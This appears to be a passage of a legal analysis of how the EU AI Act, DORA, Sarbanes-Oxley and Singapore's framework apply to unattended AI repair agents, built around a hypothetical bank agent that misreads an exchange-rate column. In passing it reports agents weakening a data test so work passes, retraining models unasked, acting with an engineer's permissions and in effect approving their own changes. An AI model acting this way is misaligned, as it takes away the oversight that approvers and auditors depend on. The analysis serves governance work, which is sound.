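| Article | What the text requires | How it probably applies to the income table |
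|---|---|---|
| 10, data governance | Providers manage the data used to train, validate and test the model, look for bias, and keep errors out as far as possible | Applies once the bank trains or tests a model on the repaired rows |
| 12, logging | The high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Covers the scoring model, and the repair only if the pipeline counts as part of the system |
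| 14, human oversight | People can monitor the system, override its output and stop it | Concerns the scoring, so nobody has to approve each repair |
| 19 and 26, keeping logs | Providers and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months | Sets a minimum for the scoring logs |
| 26, input data | Deployers ensure that input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative | Applies to every night's data |

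Article 10's strict rule about data errors doesn't cover the wrong incomes on the night they arrive, because the model only uses them to produce scores. If the bank retrains the model on the same rows in spring, they become training data and the rule applies. Until then, the bank has the looser duty in Article 26 to ensure that input data is sufficiently representative. A regulator could probably apply that duty to a table that understates the income of everyone with two jobs, but it would be harder to apply to one applicant's wrong income.

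The scoring system's logs must capture events that help identify when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. A change in the meaning of "income" looks like such an event, but the duty concerns the scoring system, and the repair happens upstream of it. The repair belongs in the log if the bank's documentation includes the pipeline in the system. If the bank instead treats the table as outside input, the log may show only that some scores fell. A cautious bank could avoid this uncertainty by storing the identifier of the latest repair with each score.

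Article 14 requires a design that lets a person oversee the scoring effectively. It also calls for the people in charge to be able to detect anomalies and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Letting a loan officer override any score is therefore not enough by itself. An officer who sees an income of €1,400 has no reason to doubt it unless somebody tells her that an agent changed the column last week.

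The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for credit decisions. An applicant refused in January may complain in September, after the minimum has passed. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* explains the minimum for deployers, and Article 19 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets the same minimum for providers, unless other laws provide otherwise. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months will not always be enough. Financial institutions must keep these logs with the documents that financial law requires, and the periods for those documents are often longer.

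### When a repair might count as a substantial modification

The Act treats a change as a substantial modification if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. After such a change, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. A company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system also takes on the provider's duties.

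Restarting a job does not change the scoring system. Mapping a renamed column to the same data restores the input that the provider assessed, so it is very unlikely to count as a substantial modification. But an agent might retrain the scoring model on the last seven days of applications instead of the last year, as the shop's agent did with its sales forecast. The new model may be less accurate than the one the provider assessed, or treat some groups worse. If the bank had bought the model from another company, this unattended repair could make the bank its provider.

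The mistaken income column falls between these cases. There is a good argument that the change is substantial, because the model now scores people on a quantity that nobody assessed. However, the agent changed the input data, not the model, and treating every data fault as a substantial modification would require new assessments even for errors that engineers correct the next morning. It seems more workable not to count short-lived faults as substantial modifications, but this reading becomes less convincing if the bank keeps using the wrong column for months.

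For systems that keep learning after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the original assessment. A provider could use this to permit monthly retraining on the previous year's applications, within fixed limits on accuracy. Permission for an agent to "repair whatever fails" probably would not qualify, because it specifies almost none of the changes in advance.

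An agent's change could also bring an older system under these duties. In general, a high-risk system already in service when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, which the Act's recitals (its explanatory introduction) equate with a substantial modification. Cuatrecasas reports that the Omnibus clarified who benefits from this grace period. A bank whose scoring model dates from 2025 might therefore have none of these duties in January 2028, but might become subject to them if an agent retrains the model.

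### DORA applies to every change in a bank's systems

Some rules that affect repair agents already apply to EU financial firms, ahead of those due in 2027. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022)), has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and others since January 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the details in technical standards.

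Article 17 of the standards covers "all changes to software, hardware, firmware components, systems, or security parameters". A bank's procedures must ensure that people specify and test changes, document their purpose, timing and expected outcome, and have a way to reverse them. The functions that approve changes must be independent of those that request and implement them. According to Recital 17, changes carry risks "regardless of their scale", and this separation should prevent conflicts of interest.

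The final text covers all changes, although banks objected to this breadth before the rules were final. In *DORA* (2023), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks, warned that "all changes" would include many minor, routine updates. It argued that a single standard would create a backlog of approvals, and that small changes to low-risk applications shouldn't need approval from a separate control function.

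Article 1 of the standards requires firms to take their size, risk and complexity into account, including in change management. A bank can read this as allowing a lighter procedure for small changes. A stricter reading is that even a lighter procedure must contain every element in Article 17, including independent approval.

*ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (Aquilina, 2026), written for Malta's financial regulator, focuses on material changes such as moving to the cloud or replacing a core platform. It advises firms to keep approvers separate from implementers and to approve such changes before they go live. This focus fits a risk-based reading, but it leaves unclear how a bank should treat a one-line edit made overnight.

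Some repairs may fall outside Article 17. Rerunning an unchanged job doesn't alter any software or settings, so it fits more naturally under Article 8, which requires procedures for restarts and recovery. Correcting a wrong balance in a table is harder to classify, because the list in Article 17 doesn't mention data. A bank could argue that an agent may overwrite customer balances without the independent approval it would need to edit code. That would be odd, because an overwritten value can be harder to recover than old code. The standards also require firms to protect the integrity of their data, so a supervisor could object on that ground.

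Testing repairs on real data, as ZeroOps and Bauplan do, may conflict with Article 16, which normally allows environments outside production to store production data only in anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised form. A bank could argue that a shallow clone stores only a list of files, but a supervisor could reply that the test reads real customers' records and stores them outside production once the repair writes changed rows.

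The article allows exceptions for specific tests and limited periods, if the relevant function approves them and the bank reports them to its risk managers. An agent can't easily arrange this approval and reporting at night. The bank could avoid the problem by testing on a version of the table in which consistent codes replace names and account numbers.

The standards also favour giving an agent its own account, because they require least privilege and users must be "identifiable for the actions performed" at all times. Identifying who acted is harder when an agent works with an engineer's permissions, as Kiro did at Amazon. Banks must log events related to changes, protect the logs against tampering and deletion, and detect when logging fails. Unlike the AI Act, the standards set no minimum retention period for these logs. Each firm decides how long to keep them based on their purpose and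 its risk assessment.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the auditor's tests

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of listed companies to assess their internal control over financial reporting every year. Internal control here means the processes that give reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable. At many larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls, following *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors.

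AS 2201 binds auditors, and it affects companies through the evidence auditors request. Auditors usually look for proof that somebody authorised and tested each change to a system that affects the accounts, and that developers could not put their own changes into production unchecked. This is a customary way of applying the standard, which lists no steps for approving a change and refers more generally to controls over "program changes, access to programs, and computer operations".

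The most serious finding is a material weakness, a flaw in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go uncaught. A company can have one even when its accounts are right. The standard also requires auditors to test a control directly, and forbids them from inferring that it works from the absence of errors in the figures. A bank therefore can't defend its repair agent just by showing that 500 unattended repairs led to no known mistake in the accounts.

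Frequent repairs could also make audits more expensive. AS 2201 lets auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if the control hasn't changed and the company's general controls over programs still work. Suppose a bank has 40 automated controls in its reporting pipeline. If none changes, the auditor may be able to carry over most of last year's results, but if an agent has edited 25 of them, the auditor has to test those 25 again. Under the standard, such a control may also depend on tables and settings, so an edit to a settings file can matter as much as an edit to the code.

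If an agent weakened a data test that a listed company relied on for its accounts, as the shop's agent weakened the test for a minimum number of orders, it would be changing a financial control. In an example from the standard that is close to the shop's refund problem, a control assumes that a file contains only positive amounts and stops being effective when negative amounts begin to appear. This can happen without any change to the code.

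A company that buys its repair agent may also need evidence about the vendor's controls. When an outside service is part of a company's financial information system, the company's auditor has to consider those controls, often through a report by the vendor's own auditor. If that report covers the period to September and the vendor replaces the agent's model in November, the company's auditor may need further evidence.

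### One unattended repair at a bank

A hypothetical European bank, also listed in New York, uses a table called `loan_totals` for its quarterly accounts and a report to its supervisor. The table includes $500 million of dollar loans, which a nightly job converts at the day's exchange rate.

One night the job fails because the supplier of exchange rates has replaced the column `rate` with `usd_eur`. The agent decides this is the same rate under a new name. It tests an edit on a shallow clone, deploys it at 02:24 and reruns the job. The data team's policy lets the agent map renamed columns without asking. At nine that morning, an engineer on the team reads the change and approves it.

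The old column held euros per dollar, 0.80, but the new one holds dollars per euro, 1.25. The dollar loans should come to €400 million but now appear as €625 million. The bank has €10 billion of loans, so the table's total rises by only 2.25% and passes a test that allows changes of up to 5%.

| Requirement | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DORA: document the change | The system stored the purpose, time and expected outcome | Passes |
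| DORA: test before use | The edit ran on a clone and passed the existing tests | Unclear, because no test checked the exchange rate |
| DORA: keep real data out of test environments | The clone gave access to real loan records | Unclear |
| DORA: independent approval | The data team's policy allowed the edit | Fails on a strict reading |
| DORA: approve emergency changes afterwards | An engineer on the same team approved it at nine | Probably fails for lack of independence |
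| DORA: be able to reverse the change | The old code remains and the job can run again | Passes |
| DORA: identity and logs | The agent used its own limited account, and it cannot alter the log | Passes |
| Sarbanes-Oxley: control over program changes | The policy authorised the edit in advance | Unclear, depending on how the auditor views the policy |
| Sarbanes-Oxley: reliance on last year's test | The currency calculation changed | Not available, so the auditor must test again |

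Most of these results would be the same if the agent had guessed correctly, because the rules mainly concern how the bank controls changes. A repair that turns out to be correct can break them just as easily.

The bank's best defence is the emergency provision in Article 17, which lets firms make urgent changes under "adequate safeguards", then document, assess and approve them afterwards. A failed job that would delay a report due that morning could reasonably qualify. But the provision would be hard to invoke for ten repairs a night, many of them to tables that nobody needed before the afternoon. The morning approval also has to be independent. The engineer belongs to the team that runs the agent and wrote its policy, so she is approving her own team's work. Having someone from another team read the change at nine would remove much of that problem with little extra work.

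Whether the bank has a material weakness under Sarbanes-Oxley depends on its other controls. AS 2201 recognises both controls that prevent errors and controls that detect them afterwards. If an accountant compares the dollar loans with the bank's lending system before each quarter's accounts, they should find the extra €225 million in time. Without such a check, the auditor would have to ask how large an error the agent could introduce before anyone noticed.

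### Can a rule or a second agent give independent approval?

A bank whose agent repairs hundreds of jobs a week can avoid waiting for a person by approving a class of changes in advance or by having a second agent approve each change. The clothing company airCloset already has an automated reviewer check repairs before merging them. No EU or US regulator appears to have decided whether either method provides the independence that financial rules require.

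The wording of DORA's standards gives a bank some room to argue that a program controlled by the risk department is part of an independent function. Article 17 requires separation between "functions", not people. The standards often refer to staff or natural persons when they concern individuals, and Article 14 of the AI Act expressly assigns oversight to natural persons. The bank can therefore argue that the Commission chose the broader word in Article 17.

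There are also practical reasons for pre-approval. People wrote and debated the rule during working hours, and it applies in the same way to the first repair and the five-hundredth. A tired engineer who approves nearly everything may add little scrutiny. Many companies already treat routine, well-understood changes as approved in advance, and AFME's 2023 warning about a backlog applies more strongly to agents than to the engineers it was written about.

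But approving a class means approving changes that nobody has seen. The bank's policy allowed the agent to map renamed columns, and the agent decided that `usd_eur` was a renamed column. In effect, the agent decided whether its own change needed approval. The provision for emergencies also suggests that a general rule cannot approve any change in advance, because otherwise there would be much less need for a special procedure to approve urgent changes afterwards.

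The answer may depend on who checks that a change belongs to the class. Suppose the bank's policy also required the new column's values to be within 10% of the previous day's, and a program outside the agent's control enforced this. The new rate of 1.25 is 56% above 0.80, so the program would have blocked the repair. A policy with such conditions, written by a team that doesn't run the agent, comes much closer to independent approval than one that relies on the agent to classify its own changes.

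Unlike a general rule, a second agent can examine the particular change. It may also be stricter than a human reviewer, as Anthropic's classifier was in the company's experiment with dangerous commands. If the law aims to prevent bad changes, requiring human review where an agent is stricter seems hard to justify.

The main objection to having a second agent review repairs is that both agents may make the same mistake. Suppose 30 of 1,000 repairs are wrong and the reviewing agent catches 80% of the wrong ones, leaving six. If 15 of the 30 come from a misunderstanding that both agents share, the reviewer catches none of those and 12 of the others, so 18 wrong repairs reach production instead of six. Two copies of one model reading the same log would probably both take `usd_eur` for the old rate. A different model that also had the supplier's documentation would have a better chance of catching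 the error.

If the data team can edit both agents' instructions, it can weaken the reviewing agent whenever repairs get stuck, so the approving function isn't meaningfully independent of the implementing one. The risk department would need to control the reviewing agent's instructions, credentials and test results. Someone in that department would also have to answer for the agent's decisions, because a supervisor can't question or discipline an agent.

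Parts of AS 2201 support each side. The standard accepts entirely automated controls on the grounds that they are generally not subject to human failure. That reasoning fits a fixed program that compares exchange rates better than it fits a language model, which may judge the same change differently on another day. The standard also treats a control as deficient if "the person performing the control" lacks the necessary authority or competence, and nobody has settled how to apply those words to a model. Under the same standard, auditors should not use the work of people with low objectivity, however competent they are. An auditor might reasonably extend that rule to a reviewing agent run by the data team.

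For now, a bank takes the least legal risk by having an independent person approve any change to code that affects its accounts or regulatory reports. It could reasonably argue for pre-approving narrow classes of changes if a separate program enforces the conditions. It would have a weaker argument for relying on a second agent alone to approve changes, though that agent could still reject bad repairs before a person reviews the rest.

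### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore has addressed AI agents more directly than the EU or US financial rules have. In January 2026, its government launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which it described as the first comprehensive guide of its kind (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

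Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, recommends in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI that humans give approval at significant checkpoints, such as before "high-stakes or irreversible actions". It also advises organisations to audit regularly whether human oversight still works, because people may trust capable agents too readily. An update in May drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and expanded the guidance on several agents working together, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the updated framework includes case studies on agents from outside vendors and on automation bias.

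Under this approach, the bank would require approval at a different point than DORA does. The agent's edit to the currency calculation is reversible while the result stays in `loan_totals`, so the bank might let it run overnight. Publishing the accounts or sending the report to the supervisor is much harder to undo, so a person should review the night's repairs before approving that step. A European bank could add this checkpoint, but it would still have to meet DORA's requirements for the edit itself.
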